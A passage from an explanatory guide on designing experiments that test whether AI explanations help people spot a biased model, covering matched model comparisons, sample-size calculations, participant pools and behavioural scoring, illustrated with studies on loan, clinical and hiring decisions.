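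The two models should also be alike in other ways. Kaufman and colleagues compared a biased model with a fair one that was of a different type and slightly less accurate (79.0% against 81.4%). Either difference could have affected readers' trust. Both models should use the same inputs, because otherwise readers could identify the biased one by seeing the word "sex" on the screen. Choosing applicants for whom both models reach the same decision also helps, because then only the explanation can reveal the bias.

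Guo and colleagues ran their own two-model test, with a language model in place of human readers. They trained one model on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. The language model then had to identify which of the two it was shown, using a list of that model's most important internal features. Listing three features raised its accuracy by 2 points and listing five raised it by 4, although three features already contained nearly all the useful information. Simulated readers can help find faults in a test with little effort, but they can't show how customers will read the screen.

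### How many people to recruit

A test comparing two groups needs about 15.7/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations. The difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations, where n is the number of people per group. A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of repeated tests to reach significance, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives about 15.7/d².

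In Kaufman and colleagues' experiments, printed contributions had a small effect on perceived bias (d = 0.22), and the fair model had a larger effect on trust (d = 0.44). Detecting the smaller effect takes 324 people per group, while the larger takes only 81, because doubling the effect size cuts the required number to a quarter.

The crossed test needs more people because it measures whether the gap between the two models is larger in one display than in the other. That comparison combines four averages instead of two, which doubles the required sample to about 31.4/d² per group, where d is now the difference between the gaps. If d is 0.22, the lender needs 648 people in each of four groups, or 2,592 in total. The invented results above show a much larger difference, with a gap of 35 points in one display and 10 in the other, so about 110 people per group would be enough to detect it.

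Small pilot studies are an unreliable basis for choosing a sample size. Kaufman and colleagues based theirs on data from 50 people, which suggested that 35 to 68 people per display would be enough for single questions. But with 25 people in each of two groups, an estimate of the effect size d can easily be wrong by 0.5. It is safer to choose a sample large enough to detect the smallest effect that would change the choice of display.

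These figures are numbers of people, not answers. If each person gives m answers and any two of them have a correlation of r, those answers provide as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For seven answers with a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.75, so 75 people who judge seven cases each provide about as much information as 131 people who judge one, even though they give 525 answers.

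### Online volunteers and professionals

Most of what researchers know about perceived fairness comes from paid online survey respondents. *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence* (van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves, 2023) reviewed 200 papers from two leading conferences, covering 283 studies. The median study of online workers had 276 participants, while the median study of domain experts or other people closely involved had 16. By the rule above, a study with two groups of 138 can reliably detect effects of about 0.34 or larger, but one with two groups of 8 can reliably detect only effects of about 1.4 or larger. Many of the smaller studies were interviews that weren't meant to compare groups, but there is still little evidence about how a judge or loan officer would respond to a change of display.

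The review also found that 91.9% of the studies observed people only once and briefly. Among the studies whose participants' location the reviewers could identify, 54% used only people in the United States, and none had participants from Africa. Over a third did not report what participants were paid. A lender in Kenya or Brazil can therefore use the methods from this research more safely than its results.

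Volunteers are reasonable substitutes for loan customers, who are also mostly lay people, though volunteers haven't just been refused a loan. They are poor substitutes for doctors and judges. The person running the test can also influence people's answers. The reviewers cite an experiment in which people were 2.5 times as likely to favour a product when they believed the interviewer had developed it, so a bank's design team shouldn't introduce the new screen as its own work.

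Some tests have involved professionals. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan had clinicians diagnose hospital patients from case descriptions, with help from either a standard AI model or a systematically biased one. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone, The Hospitalist reported.

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, or about 9 with explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the explanations showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians didn't use this evidence of bias well enough to recover their accuracy. The explanations would have looked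 more successful if the researchers had tested only the standard model, because clinicians who saw it with explanations did over 4 points better than they did without AI.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs, and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed. A third of participants worked alone, a third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The screen gave each applicant an overall grade and used plus and minus signs to show how each characteristic had contributed to it.

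The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. These professionals were still as likely to follow its advice as the other group was to follow the fair AI. Without AI, choices slightly favoured women, but with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. Both AI groups saw the plus and minus signs, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt. It does show that warning professionals about a bias may not stop them from acting on it, even when the screen displays the bias.

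Professionals may also do better with more time. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that human recruiters at a large Danish job portal produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI did alone, and that more deliberation led to fairer results. A test that gives loan officers ten minutes per case is therefore a poor guide to how they will decide when the job gives them two.

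### Score decisions as well as opinions

What people say can differ from what they decide. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, 51% of the professionals had said they preferred male applicants, yet those who worked without AI favoured women overall. In Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, people who recognised the model's bias still approved fewer women when they had the chart. A tester who asked only for opinions would have counted that chart as a success.

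The crossed test can measure behaviour with the same calculation. Loan officers decide a set of cases for which the lender knows which of the model's recommendations are wrong. Overriding a wrong recommendation counts as a hit, and overriding a right one counts as a false alarm. An officer who overrides everything or nothing has a d′ of zero. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection in this way to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

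Such tests are expensive, and a checklist is a cheaper alternative. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) give the example of a checklist item confirming that staff know about their tendency to trust AI too much. They warn that checklists can create an assumption of compliance without making oversight effective, and suggest adding experiments where a checklist gives no clear result. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study had been explicitly warned about the discriminatory AI, so they would have nearly satisfied that item.

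A test before launch also can't show what staff will do after months of routine use. Van Berkel and colleagues recommend following one-off studies with longer ones in the field. For example, a lender could add a few invented applications with known errors to its officers' normal workload each month, and track how many errors the officers catch and how many sound recommendations they overturn.
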